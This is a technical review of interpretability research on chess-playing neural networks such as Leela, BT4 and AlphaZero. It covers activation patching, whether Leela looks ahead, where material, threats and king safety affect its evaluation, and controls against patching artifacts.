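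One of his observations applies only to moves. In most of his graphs, the effect of patching "other" squares jumps at the last layer. The square responsible is usually where Leela's preferred move in the corrupted position would land. Copying that square's vector gives that move part of the high score it has in the corrupted run, and the softmax then lowers the correct move's probability. The value head doesn't score individual moves, so its output can't fall for this reason. Using the map for moves to interpret the evaluation would therefore overstate the importance of these squares.

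Cruz next used the 609 puzzles described earlier to test what happens when Leela rates two first moves, A and B, as plausible. As expected, patching the target square of move B made Leela more likely to play A. Patching the target square of the third move in line B often did so too, and patching line A's squares had the corresponding effect on B. Cruz concludes that Leela considers more than one line.

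The two halves of this result are less independent than they look. Suppose A and B have all the probability between them. Then

$$p_A + p_B = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \ln\frac{p_A}{1-p_A} = -\ln\frac{p_B}{1-p_B}$$

and anything that damages B must help A by the same amount. The experiment is good evidence that the third move of line B supports its first move, even when Leela may play A instead. It doesn't show that Leela compares the lines, because two separate computations that feed the same softmax would give the same result. L12H12 fits the picture of separate computations, since it carried information within each line and hardly at all between them. In a few positions that Cruz built by hand, with two different mates available, it did connect the two lines.

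The evaluation would be a better place to look for a comparison, because a player with two winning moves needs only one of them. Jenner described a test of this to Filan. In a few puzzles with two ways to start a mating sequence, Leela's evaluation stayed high when the team interfered with one of the moves, but fell by more than the two separate effects combined when they interfered with both. Jenner compared this to a logical "or". The team never published the experiment, because they had no easy way to find enough suitable puzzles.

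If that result holds, noising one site at a time would miss both mating lines, just as it misses both inputs of an OR gate.

Lin and colleagues used another method to study competing moves in BT4, removing one sparse feature at a time and recording how the probability of each candidate move changed. They found that the features behind different candidate moves form largely parallel pathways. In one position, White can mate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. They traced the mating move's low probability to features that put too much weight on defensive duties connected with the pawn on g2. This is a detailed account of a single decision, but it concerns move probabilities and does not show what BT4's evaluation depended on.

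### Does this amount to search?

Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead along one line of play. In his blog post, Jenner distinguishes this from search, which would also require Leela to compare several lines. He strongly suspects that Leela sometimes does this, but the published experiments did not test for it.

A LessWrong user called p.b. objected that the results don't even establish look-ahead, because Leela might have learned patterns that span several moves. In the knight puzzle, a network could learn from enough games that a knight move to g6 is promising when the enemy king stands on h8, has no access to g8, and faces a rook that can reach the h-file. It could then learn exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4. This network would need information about h4 to recognise the pattern, so patching h4 would hurt it just as much. But it would not work through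 the moves, and it would fail on combinations whose exceptions it had not seen in training.

Jenner replied that the difference between a learned pattern and an algorithm is one of degree. A network could learn this pattern for these exact squares, for any mate on the h-file, for any mate by a rook, or for tactics in general, and at some point the pattern becomes hard to distinguish from an algorithm. He places Leela somewhere in the middle. He thinks the attention heads are the best evidence for something fairly general, because the same heads take part in many different positions.

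Later in 2024, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by p.b., tested the idea on Leela's evaluation. If Leela picks the first move of a mating line because it has found the mate, it should also predict a win. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of 1,895 composed problems in which White has exactly one winning move. In the mating problems it solved, however, it gave White only about a 40% chance of winning, whatever the length of the mate, compared with about 30% in those it failed. Leela seemed to find many of the moves without detecting the forced mate.

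The average win probability also dropped towards zero as White's material deficit grew, even among problems where Leela chose the winning move. Leela's evaluation seemed to follow the piece count even where it was misleading. But this is a correlation across different problems, and those with the largest deficits may also have the most obscure solutions. It also does not show where in the computation material affects the evaluation.

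Jenner answered that the problems were probably too hard. Leela could have found many first moves because they looked natural, without noticing why they win. The weak-network filter makes such lucky guesses less likely in his own dataset. The win probabilities measured by Sandmann and colleagues give this reply some support, because the gap between solved and failed positions was much wider in the puzzles than in the composed problems. But even in the solved puzzles the average was 63.0%, which is low for positions with a clearly winning move.

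Sandmann and colleagues also repeated the patching on the puzzles where Leela drops the winning move. The third move's target square was again unusually important in the middle to late layers. They then ran the value head on the positions after the winning move and after the move Leela preferred. In 97.0% of the puzzles, it gave the player a better chance of winning after the winning move than after Leela's, so a program that tried both moves and compared the evaluations would usually have chosen correctly. Leela evidently does not make this comparison reliably within a single run, even though it represents part of the winning line.

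Jenner and p.b. ended up disagreeing less than the titles of their write-ups suggest. Jenner finds it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and p.b. accepts that the results are compatible with a mixture of pattern recognition and some look-ahead.

They also discussed testing the evaluation more directly by training a network both to choose moves and to predict forced mates, with one tactical pattern removed from the mate examples only. The network should still recognise mates of the missing kind if it works out positions by following its own moves, but not if it relies on stored patterns. Jenner expected the network to succeed for a narrow pattern and was less sure about a broad one, such as all mates on the back rank. He added that success would be more likely if the two outputs shared most of their computation, as Leela's do.

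Much of this dispute doesn't matter for locating what drives the evaluation. If patching h4 lowers the win log odds, the evaluation depends on information stored there, whether Leela retrieved a familiar pattern or worked through the moves. An experimenter can fairly conclude that the evaluation uses information on the square where the rook would give mate. Claiming that Leela has calculated the mate would need further evidence, for example that patching the same site has a similar effect for mating patterns absent from training.

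### What these pairs cannot locate

Jenner and colleagues chose their pairs of positions to expose hidden tactics, and the two positions in a pair never differ by more than a pawn in material. Their patching results therefore can't show where Leela represents an ordinary material advantage.

Many of the puzzles involve attacks on the king, but a patch may transfer only the information that a mate works, not an assessment of the king's shelter. A weakened shelter often matters only ten or twenty moves later and leaves the player with several reasonable moves in the current position. The puzzle set excludes such positions because each puzzle must have one clearly winning move and a forced line.

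The experiments came closest to testing threats, since a tactical line usually consists of threats. But the results concern threats that a weak network overlooks, and they combine attacks on pieces with attacks on the king. The simplest threat, an attack on a hanging piece, would rarely pass the filters.

The selection also covers only a narrow part of chess. Jenner and colleagues kept only 2.5% of their initial puzzles, and even the full collection consists only of tactical positions. Jenner says, based on informal observation, that the mechanisms are much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from making good decisions in normal ones. L12H12 and the third move's target square may therefore contribute little to Leela's evaluation of a quiet middlegame.

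## Where material, threats and king safety act on the value

No published study has built separate pairs of positions for material, threats and king safety and used patching to measure how each affects Leela's value output. The closest work is Jenner and colleagues' patching of tactical puzzles, but a single hidden tactic can involve all three concepts. The remaining evidence comes from other methods, and most of it concerns a different network or output.

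| Evidence | Network | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Probes and regressions | AlphaZero | How well activations predict a concept, and how well concepts predict the value |
| Removing or adding features | BT4, a successor of Leela | Move probabilities |
| Concept preferences and steering | Leela | Move probabilities and puzzles solved |
| Patching on tactical puzzles | Leela | Move probabilities and win log odds |

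A well-chosen pair would give different patching results depending on how Leela arrives at its evaluation. Nobody has yet run the tests proposed below.

### Material

The value head has its own weights for each of the 64 squares, so it could read each piece on its own square and add up the contributions. Leela would then need no attention to evaluate material. Alternatively, attention heads in an earlier layer could total the material across the board and write the total to other squares. Later layers could use this total for other purposes, such as rating trades, since trading pieces usually helps the player who is ahead.

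The knight pair described earlier, in which only the clean position has a white knight on c3, can separate these two designs. At each layer $\ell$, an experimenter would noise the clean run in two ways:

1. Copy only the vector on c3 from the corrupted run, and record the normalised effect $E_{\ell,\text{c3}}$.
2. Copy the vectors on the other 63 squares, keep the clean vector on c3, and record $E_{\ell,\text{rest}}$.

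Before layer 0, the architecture fixes the two effects at 1 and 0. After that they depend on what Leela does with the knight. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Place of the patch | Direct reading: c3 | Direct reading: other 63 | Gathered total: c3 | Gathered total: other 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Before layer 5 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
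| Before layer 10 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| After layer 14 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.96 |

If the value head reads the knight directly from c3, patching c3 still has a large effect at the end of the body. If Leela instead adds the knight to a total stored on other squares, the effect moves to those squares. The crossover is the first layer where patching the other 63 squares has a larger effect than patching c3. In the invented example, it falls between layers 5 and 10. Testing both patches at the input to every layer and at the final output takes 32 runs per pair, while mapping every square at every layer takes 960.

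The same runs also give the denoising result, since the recovery from restoring only c3 is $1 - E_{\ell,\text{rest}}$. If the two effects sum to well below 1, either c3 or the rest of the board can largely preserve the evaluation alone. This could happen if c3 keeps its record of the knight after attention heads have copied it elsewhere. If they sum to well above 1, preserving the evaluation requires both.

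A crossover would show that the relevant information had left c3, but not that it had become a material count, because removing the knight also changes White's legal moves and the type of endgame. A third position, with the knight on b1 instead of c3, would help test for a material count. If a site away from both squares holds only a material total, copying its activations from the b1 run should hardly change the evaluation, while copying them from the run without the knight should lower it. If copying from the b1 run changes the evaluation a lot, the site depends on where the knight stands. A small change would be consistent with a material total but wouldn't prove it, because the knight might be equally good on both squares.

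#### Probes in AlphaZero

The best evidence that a chess network computes a material total comes from AlphaZero. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* fitted linear probes to each of the network's 20 blocks at many points during training, using 100,000 positions from human games for most concepts. A penalty on the weights forced each probe to rely on few of the 16,384 activations in a block. The paper scored the probes with $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

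Probes could predict each player's piece count at every layer, including the input. They could predict the difference between the two counts only after training, and their accuracy then rose with depth. An unrestricted linear probe could compute this difference from the input, but the penalty on these probes keeps them from using the many weights required. The rise suggests that AlphaZero concentrates the material difference in a small number of activations, as it would have to if it gathered the total in one place. Part of the contrast between the counts and their difference may come from the data, since each player's count varies widely between the opening and the endgame while the difference usually stays small.

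By contrast, Stockfish's own material score combines piece values with adjustments for the position. In well-trained networks, linear probes could read this score best in an early block and much less well in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero uses this information in an intermediate step, then discards it or encodes it in a way that a linear probe can't read. The two findings can both be true if AlphaZero computes its own compact material balance, which differs from Stockfish's valuation.

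McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value output $v$ from the differences in piece counts:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh\left(w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q + b\right)$$

Here $d_P$ is the player's number of pawns minus the opponent's, and the other differences are defined the same way for knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the fitted weights had moved close to the piece values chess players use. A second regression used six Stockfish terms, each divided by its standard deviation. Material began to receive weight at about 16,000 steps, and threats, king safety and mobility at about 32,000.

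This second regression is unusually relevant here because it relates all three concepts to a value output. But the player with more material often has more threats too, so the weights don't show how much the value would change if only the threats changed. A regression on the output also can't show where in the network a concept has its effect. McGrath and colleagues say their probing measures correlation, not causation.

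The layer depths found in AlphaZero don't carry over to Leela either. AlphaZero uses convolutions, which pass information only between neighbouring squares in each layer, so it needs several layers to relate distant pieces. Leela's attention heads can connect any two squares in one layer.

#### Features in BT4

Lin and colleagues studied a transformer much closer to Leela. For each layer of BT4, they trained one sparse replacement for the attention step and another for the feed-forward step. Each replacement has 16,384 features, of which only 30 can be active on a square at a time. An active feature adds a fixed direction $w$ to the square's vector, multiplied by its activation $a$. To test a feature's influence, they changed the residual stream $h$ to

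$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\, a\, w$$

and ran the remaining layers of the real network. Setting $\alpha = -1$ removes the feature's contribution. Setting $\alpha = -2$ replaces it with its opposite. The replacements are approximate, with an average error of up to 0.3 times the size of the output they imitate.

To check what a feature represents, they wrote a rule and compared it with the squares where the feature was active. Precision is the share of those active squares that satisfy the rule, and recall is the share of squares satisfying the rule where the feature is active. One feature in layer 0 marks the opponent's knights and another marks the player's own pawns, both with 100% precision and recall. The two whole-board features described earlier are in layer 14, at the other end of the network. The one for very low values has a precision of 83.1% and a recall of 77.7%, and its recall is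 far higher than that of the high-value feature.

This is roughly consistent with BT4 starting with individual pieces and ending with an evaluation spread over the board. But piece detectors at layer 0 are unsurprising, because the input already marks each piece on its square. The late features respond to winning or losing positions whatever the reason, so they aren't specific to material. Lin and colleagues did not trace a path from the piece detectors to the value features or test whether the value head uses them.

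Two simple experiments would narrow this gap. Running the knight pair through BT4 would show whether the high-value feature weakens when White loses the knight. Removing that feature from all 64 squares and recording the win, draw and loss probabilities would show whether the evaluation depends on it. The crossover test also works on BT4, but its effects may not start at exactly 1 and 0 because BT4's input step already mixes information from the whole board.

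### Threats

A threat involves at least two squares, the attacker's and the target's, so Leela has to combine information from both. In the pair for ordinary threats, Black's knight stands either on a6, where White's bishop on d3 can capture it without loss, or on b6, where it is safe. The bishop attacks the same squares in both positions. Before layer 0, only a6 and b6 differ, so patching d3 has no effect. If patching d3 changes the evaluation at a later layer, attention must have moved information about the knight to the bishop's square.

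If Leela instead records the threat at its target, patching a6 and b6 together should still have a large effect. If it adds the expected gain to a material total, the effect should move to the squares that hold the total. A hanging knight is worth almost as much to White as one already captured, so Leela may not need to represent threats and material separately.

A third position, the same board with the knight removed, could test this. White is a bishop ahead in that position. An experimenter would copy one site's activations into the run with the safe knight, first from the run with the hanging knight and then from the run without a knight. If the site encodes the material balance that Leela predicts after captures, both copies should raise White's win probability by a similar amount. If it encodes only that White can capture something, the copy from the run without a knight should have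 little effect.

Some threats can't be isolated by changing the board. In an example from McGrath and colleagues, a queen is pinned to its own king, so moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. An experimenter could instead alter the activations that encode the threat, but McGrath and colleagues warn that this may put the network into a state that no real position produces.

#### How threats appear in AlphaZero

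In AlphaZero, probes predicted Stockfish's threat score increasingly well over the first blocks, but much less well in the late ones. They did better on narrower concepts, accurately detecting whether a queen was open to capture and whether the opponent threatened checkmate. Their accuracy for checkmate threats kept rising through the network.

AlphaZero may have the information despite the low scores for the broad concept, since it may value threats differently from Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues also describe how a sparse probe can miss information that moves with the pieces. Suppose the network marks a capturable queen on whichever square it occupies. Because a sparse probe uses few weights, it can cover only the squares where this happens most often.

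One probe predicted Stockfish's total score from AlphaZero's activations at the tenth block. Its most extreme errors included 12 positions in which it rated White's chances much higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Many were halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation does not need to account for this, because its search plays out exchanges before it relies on the score. AlphaZero's activations may already have partly reflected the loss of the queen, which would fit an expected material balance. This evidence comes from a dozen extreme cases in a test set of 30,000 positions.

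#### Threat features and a missed mate in BT4

Lin and colleagues found features for several kinds of attack and defence. The descriptions in this table follow their verification rules, simplified:

| Layer | Squares on which the feature is active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Squares that an opposing rook defends along its rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| 1 | Squares where the opposing queen threatens immediate mate | 67.0% | 10.0% |
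| 3 | The player's rook or queen, exposed when a check forces the king aside | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| 6 | Opposing pieces that the player's pawns can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| 8 | Squares where an opposing rook or queen may soon give check | 98.3% | 39.5% |
| 13 | Squares where the player's queen or rook can give check | 64.5% | 75.2% |

One feature closely matches pawn captures, but the features for rarer tactics cover only a small share of cases. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall partly to overly broad rules, since BT4 divides one human concept among several features. They interpret the layer-13 feature as marking squares for checkmate, but their rule accepts any check, so the percentages don't show that the feature is specific to checkmate.

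Features of this kind appear from the beginning of the network to near its end. If Leela is similar, patching a threat pair may show effects at many depths instead of at a single layer where threats enter the evaluation. But precision and recall only measure whether a feature matches a rule. To learn what the features do, Lin and colleagues intervened on them in the position mentioned earlier, where BT4 prefers a pawn capture to an immediate checkmate by the queen on h7.

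The mate works because White's bishop on d3 also controls h7. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry this information from d3 to h7. Blocking that route in all three lowered the probability of the mating move from 28.75% to 23.35%. Applying $\alpha = -2$ to the features lowered it to 0.7%, but this shows the effect of giving BT4 the opposite signal. Blocking the route is the better guide to how much the move depends on these three features, and the small drop suggests that the information also reaches h7 in other ways.

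Black's knight on g7 blocks Black's rook on f7 from defending h7. A layer-0 feature for rook defence is active on g7 but not on h7. Lin and colleagues copied its activation from g7 to h7, as though the rook defended both squares, and the mating move's probability fell to 9.32%. A later feature for queen moves to h7 dropped to zero, and the layer-13 feature in the table fell by 31.5%. This is good evidence that the move depends on information about defenders. The intervention resembles activation patching, except that the copied activation comes from another square in the same run.

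Their third finding concerns White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate. They compared removing the pawn from the board with removing its layer-0 feature:

| Move | Original position | Without the g2 pawn | Without the pawn's feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.26% | 1.20% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.61% | 0.28% |

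The two edits have nearly the same effect, which is mostly to be expected, because deleting a pawn's marker on its own square in the first layer is close to deleting the pawn. Similarly, patching the changed square at the start of Leela reproduces the corrupted evaluation. It is harder to explain why the pawn matters so much for a mate that doesn't involve it.

Lin and colleagues argue that BT4 gives too much weight to defence. The g2 pawn protects White's queen on h3, and removing the pawn's feature weakened a later feature for queen exchanges by 37%. They take this to mean that BT4 treats the queen as secure while the pawn is there, and so is less likely to move it. Without the pawn, a feature for checks by an opposing rook or queen also shifted from g2 to g7, which they say makes the capture on g7 look dangerous.

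Direct tests of this explanation produced small effects. Steering the queen-exchange feature with $\alpha = -2$ raised the probability of the mating move by only 3.62%, compared with about 62 percentage points from removing the pawn's feature. Copying the check feature from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture from 35.78% to 32.58%, whereas removing the pawn lowered it to 0.26%. The proposed chain may be part of the cause, but most of the effect remains unexplained. The failure is also rare. BT4 chose the correct move in 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles, so this position is weak evidence of how it usually handles threats.

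All these results concern move probabilities. White can mate immediately with or without the g2 pawn, so an accurate evaluation would be close to a certain win in both positions. If BT4's win probability was already high with the pawn on the board, the pawn affected the move probabilities but not the evaluation. If the win probability was low with the pawn and rose without it, the defensive features may affect the evaluation too. Repeating the interventions and recording the value head's output would settle this.

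### King safety

King safety is the hardest of the three to isolate because it depends on the arrangement of several pawns and pieces. Leela could store it on the king's square, on the squares of the pawns in front of the king, or on the attackers' squares. Moving a pawn in front of the king also changes the pawn structure and often the king's legal moves. If the king is weak enough for the evaluation to drop sharply, the opponent usually has a concrete attack, so the pair of positions also tests the effect of threats.

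Comparing the same change with and without queens on the board can reduce this problem, because an exposed king is normally in more danger while the opponent still has a queen. Suppose Black's king is on g8 and a pawn in front of it stands on either g7 or g5. Testing both pawn placements with both queens present and again with both missing gives four positions. The material difference is the same in all four, and the pawn move damages the pawn structure in both pairs.

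For each site, an experimenter would patch within the pair with queens and within the pair without queens, then subtract:

$$K_{\ell,s} = \Delta f^{\,\text{queens}}_{\ell,s} - \Delta f^{\,\text{no queens}}_{\ell,s}$$

Here $\Delta f$ is the change in win log odds from patching square $s$ at layer $\ell$. Before layer 0, only g7 and g5 can have an effect in either pair. In later layers, $K$ should grow on g8 if Leela stores its assessment of the exposed king there, or on the queen's square if it stores the assessment with the attacker. The subtraction is imperfect because queens also bring threats and mobility, so the experimenter would still have to exclude positions with an immediate tactic.

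#### A strong signal on the king's square

The king's square is an obvious place to look for king safety, though a strong signal there need not mean the king is in danger. For example, an informal analysis of a small transformer trained only to predict moves looked at the direction along which the king's vector varied most after the final layer. The positions with the most extreme values along that direction all had the king in check from a rook or queen.

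That may reflect move prediction rather than king safety, because a king in check very often has to move and this network depends on the king's vector to predict king moves. Dividing the vector by ten usually cut the probability of a king move from above 10% to below 1%. Exceptions included castling, which also involves the rook, and positions where the king had to escape check. Individual numbers in the vector seemed to respond to narrower facts, such as a diagonal check from a queen or a knight about to give check.

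An experiment on Leela could have the same problem. If the king is in check in only one position of a pair, the activation at its square may reflect the check or the need to move rather than how well the king is sheltered. It is safer to choose pairs in which neither king is in check and to note any difference in the king's legal moves.

#### How much each layer favours safe moves

The most detailed evidence about king safety in Leela itself comes from Sandmann and colleagues, who measured how strongly each layer favours moves that improve a given Stockfish 8 term. Let $\pi_\ell(m)$ be the probability of move $m$ when the policy head reads layer $\ell$ directly. For a concept $c$ in position $s$, where move $m$ leads to position $s_m$, the layer's preference is

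$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

A layer's preference for a concept is the average change in that concept when moves are picked according to the layer's probabilities. Suppose a player has two legal moves, one that improves their king safety by 40 centipawns and one that worsens it by 10. A layer that gives these moves probabilities of 20% and 80% has a preference of 0, and a layer that gives them 60% and 40% has a preference of 20 centipawns.

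Sandmann and colleagues computed Leela's preferences in 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. The values fluctuated until layer 5 and stayed fairly stable from layer 6 to layer 10. From layer 11 onwards, Leela increasingly favoured moves that protect its own king or reduce the opponent's threats, while its preference for creating threats and exposing the opponent's king declined. All four preferences ended at similar values, but the researchers warn against comparing absolute values between concepts, because many of the terms are zero in many positions. The trends across layers are more reliable.

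They argue that this late shift towards safe play explains why Leela drops winning moves that an earlier layer had ranked first. In 63.4% of those puzzles, the winning move was still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward step displaced it. Because that step works on each square separately, the information behind the change had already reached the squares concerned.

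To test whether the preference for safety causes the failures, researchers calculated which direction in the residual stream would most increase each concept preference in Leela's final output. They averaged each direction over squares and positions, then added it to or subtracted it from all 64 squares at one layer. The best setting reduced the weight on opponent threats at layer 13. With this change, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved, raising its success rate on 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to about 92.4%. In a separate set of 8,595 puzzles with dropped solutions, the same setting recovered 71.7% of the solutions.

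The evidence for king safety in the narrow sense is weaker than these numbers suggest. Steering against Leela's concern for its own king helped only in the last layers and reached at most 90.9%. The other three directions, for both sides' threats and the opponent's exposed king, reached between 91.8% and 92.4%. The steering vector was also large, at half the average length of a square's vector in the best setting. Because the same vector was applied to every square, the result can't show which squares hold information about safety.

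The directions may also represent types of move more than the concepts. In 98.3% of the puzzles with dropped solutions, the winning first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues consider whether steering a concept might just make such moves more likely.

#### From move preferences to the value

If Leela's evaluation reflected the moves it would choose, evidence about moves would say more about the value. Sandmann and colleagues checked how closely the two agree. A consistent network's evaluation of a position should equal the average of its evaluations one move later, weighted by its own move probabilities:

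$$V(s) \approx \sum_m \pi(m)\,V(s_m)$$

$V$ is any of the three outcome probabilities, from the perspective of the player to move in $s$. In the puzzles with dropped solutions, the average win probability calculated from the next positions was 23.0%, close to the direct reading of 21.6% reported earlier. The winning move contributed 56% of the calculated figure. In solved puzzles, the calculated figure was 70.4%, further from the direct reading of 63.0%.

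In a single position, Leela's direct evaluation can differ greatly from the policy-weighted average of its evaluations after each move. In one example, Black can force mate by sacrificing the queen on b1. Leela's policy head gives the sacrifice a probability of 36.0%, and Leela puts Black's win probability after it at 99.3%. Every other move leaves Black with almost no chance, so the weighted average is about 36%. Yet Leela's direct evaluation gives Black only 8.3%, which is much closer to what one would expect if the sacrifice were not available.

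Evidence about move preferences therefore can't replace evidence about the value. The steering experiment would be easy to repeat while also recording the value head's output. If steering makes a winning sacrifice the top-ranked move but hardly changes the win log odds, it acts mainly on move choice. If the win log odds also rise, the same information probably affects both outputs.

An experimenter could also pass each layer's activations to the value head and regress the resulting win log odds on Stockfish's material, threats and king safety terms. Like the regressions on AlphaZero, this would only measure correlation, but it would show roughly where in the network each concept starts to predict the evaluation, and so where to patch first.

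## Controls that separate a located feature from general disturbance

A patch can change Leela's evaluation just by disturbing the network. For example, writing meaningless numbers into an important square would probably lower Leela's evaluation of a won position. The tests proposed for material, threats and king safety all use a change in the win log odds as evidence that the patched site held information about the concept, so they need controls to distinguish that cause from general disturbance.

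### States that match no position

Suppose two positions differ only in that Black's king is on g8 in the clean one and on h8 in the corrupted one. Before layer 0, each square's vector depends only on what stands there, so patching g8 alone gives Leela a board with no black king, and patching h8 alone gives it a board with two. Neither kind of board appeared in any training game. Jenner and colleagues' program can generate pairs like this. Pawn moves cause a milder problem. If the edit moves a black pawn from h7 to h6, patching only one of those squares leaves Black with one pawn too few or too many, although the two original positions have the same material.

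Patching in later layers can leave the patched and unpatched activations contradicting each other. In the knight pair, attention heads may have copied the information that White has a knight on c3 to many other squares by layer 8. If c3 is then patched from the run without the knight, its vector represents an empty square while the vectors for those other squares still represent a knight there. The evaluation might fall because Leela has lost information about the knight, or because later layers respond oddly to the contradiction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, warns that a clean activation may not fit the corrupted context.

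The original version of Leela, which Sandmann and colleagues used, takes game history as part of its input, which can create a further mismatch between the clean and corrupted runs. Their clean positions came with real game histories, but their corrupted positions had none. A patch also transfers any difference between the histories given to the two runs. Using the same history for both avoids this, but the edited board then no longer follows from that history, because a pawn has disappeared without being captured.

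Mixed states are a general problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the example of natural states that all lie inside a circle of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the circle's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its top point gives a point $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, which is outside the circle even though each coordinate is within its natural range. They show that, if one tries enough combinations, some will fall outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes. Patching one square in Leela also combines states this way, because the square's 768 numbers come from one real run and the numbers on the other 63 squares come from another.

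Pushing activations outside their natural range is not always harmful. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect later steps. At the end of Leela's body, for example, unusual activations can't change the evaluation if they lie along directions that the value head doesn't use.

Grant and colleagues illustrate a harmful divergence with a small network that has three hidden units and assigns an input to class A if their sum is positive. Natural members of class A activate the first or second unit and never the third. Grant and colleagues took an input from class B and added the average difference between the two classes. The network then assigned it to class A, as expected, but only because the third unit had switched on, a route the network never uses on natural inputs.

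### How often do patches work for the wrong reason?

Makelov and colleagues constructed such a hidden pathway in 2023, and Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed how common these pathways are. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) made the question testable by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways are inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behave normally. Switching them off after an intervention shows whether the intervention's success depended on them.

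The obvious check is to measure how far the patched activation lies from natural ones, but this worked badly. In a task where the models choose between "he" and "she", interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did, by two common distance measures. Liu and Chen did better by looking at later layers:

1. They recorded the usual range of each feed-forward neuron in natural runs that gave the same answer.
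2. They repeated the intervention while forcing every later neuron to stay within its range.
3. They measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared.

On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models.

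Liu and Chen then applied the check to the models without planted pathways. For whole-vector patches, the kind that copies one square's activations in Leela, no successful intervention depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. Across all the standard methods, at most 0.8% of successes did so for any model and task. This suggests that ordinary patches rarely rely on hidden routes, but the check would have missed many of them. In the models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that involved out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that involved only unnatural combinations. A state made from two chess positions is most likely to be unnatural in this second way. The check also did not cover attention.

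The greatest risk came from methods that search for an effective direction. When Liu and Chen trained such a method on the he-or-she task with detectable pathways present, 81% to 100% of its successes relied on those pathways. A search of Leela's activations for the direction that changes the evaluation most could also find one that relies on such pathways. Copying a square's activations from another position involves no such search.

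The range check could be adapted to Leela. A run computes 15 × 64 × 1,024 = 983,040 feed-forward neuron values. If the permitted ranges cover 99.8% of natural values, about 2,000 values will fall outside them even in an ordinary run, so the experimenter should apply the same limits to the unpatched run and count only the extra change in the patched run. Leela's evaluation has no fixed answer classes, so the ranges could come from positions with a similar win probability.

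### Normalisation rescales the rest of the square

Leela's normalisation adds a side effect, because it acts on the residual stream itself. Suppose that patching an attention head adds a change $\delta$ to a square's vector $v$, that both have a mean of zero, and that $\delta$ is at right angles to $v$. The normalisation then multiplies everything that was already on the square by

$$\frac{\|v\|}{\sqrt{\|v\|^2+\|\delta\|^2}}$$

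relative to the unpatched run. If $\delta$ is half as long as $v$, the factor is 0.89. A patch that was meant to change only king safety would also weaken whatever the square stored about material by 11%. Conversely, removing a component that makes up 20% of the squared length strengthens the rest by 12%.

Whole-square patches avoid part of this problem because the inserted vector has already passed through the same normalisation as the one it replaces, so it enters the layer at a normal size. Adding a steering vector is riskier. Sandmann and colleagues' best steering vector was half as long as a typical square's vector, so if it was at right angles to the existing information, it also weakened that information by roughly 11% on every square. Adding an unrelated vector of the same length would show how much of the improvement came from this weakening.

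### Other components can hide or exaggerate an effect

Researchers use the term self-repair for the way backup heads and other components make up for a disabled one. Its size shows up when the experimenter patches in both directions. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction:

$$\mathrm{INT} = f(x) - f(\text{noised}) - f(\text{denoised}) + f(\tilde{x})$$

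An interaction of zero means the patch has the same effect whether the rest of the network comes from the clean run or the corrupted one. One attention head in GPT-2 small that copies the correct name had a denoising effect of 2.58 and an interaction of −2.28, so its noising effect was only 0.29. It ranked first of 144 heads by denoising and twelfth by noising.

The size of the interaction depends on how much the two runs' activations differ. When the prompts differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. With less similar prompts, the correlation fell to about 0.5, and in some larger models to between 0.10 and 0.15. Near-identical chess positions should therefore reduce the interaction. But a one-pawn edit that allows or prevents a mate could still change the middle-layer activations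 a lot, so the experimenter should measure the interaction instead of assuming it is small.

A partly corrupted network can perform worse than a more heavily corrupted one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in a known circuit, which lowered the model's preference for the correct name by about 4.8. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. When only the circuit was corrupted, the remaining clean heads pushed the model towards the wrong name. A single patch in Leela could do similar damage if the unpatched components respond badly to the mix of clean and corrupted activations.

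Researchers disagree about why self-repair happens. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components are active all along, rather than switching on when another component fails, as the word "backup" suggests. They studied four language models that judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect. They then weakened and reversed this signal in steps and measured how much other components contributed at each step. The contribution of a component that switches on should stay flat and then rise, but most contributions changed in a straight line. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these opposed the main signal. Removing the signal also removes their opposition to it, which looks like repair.

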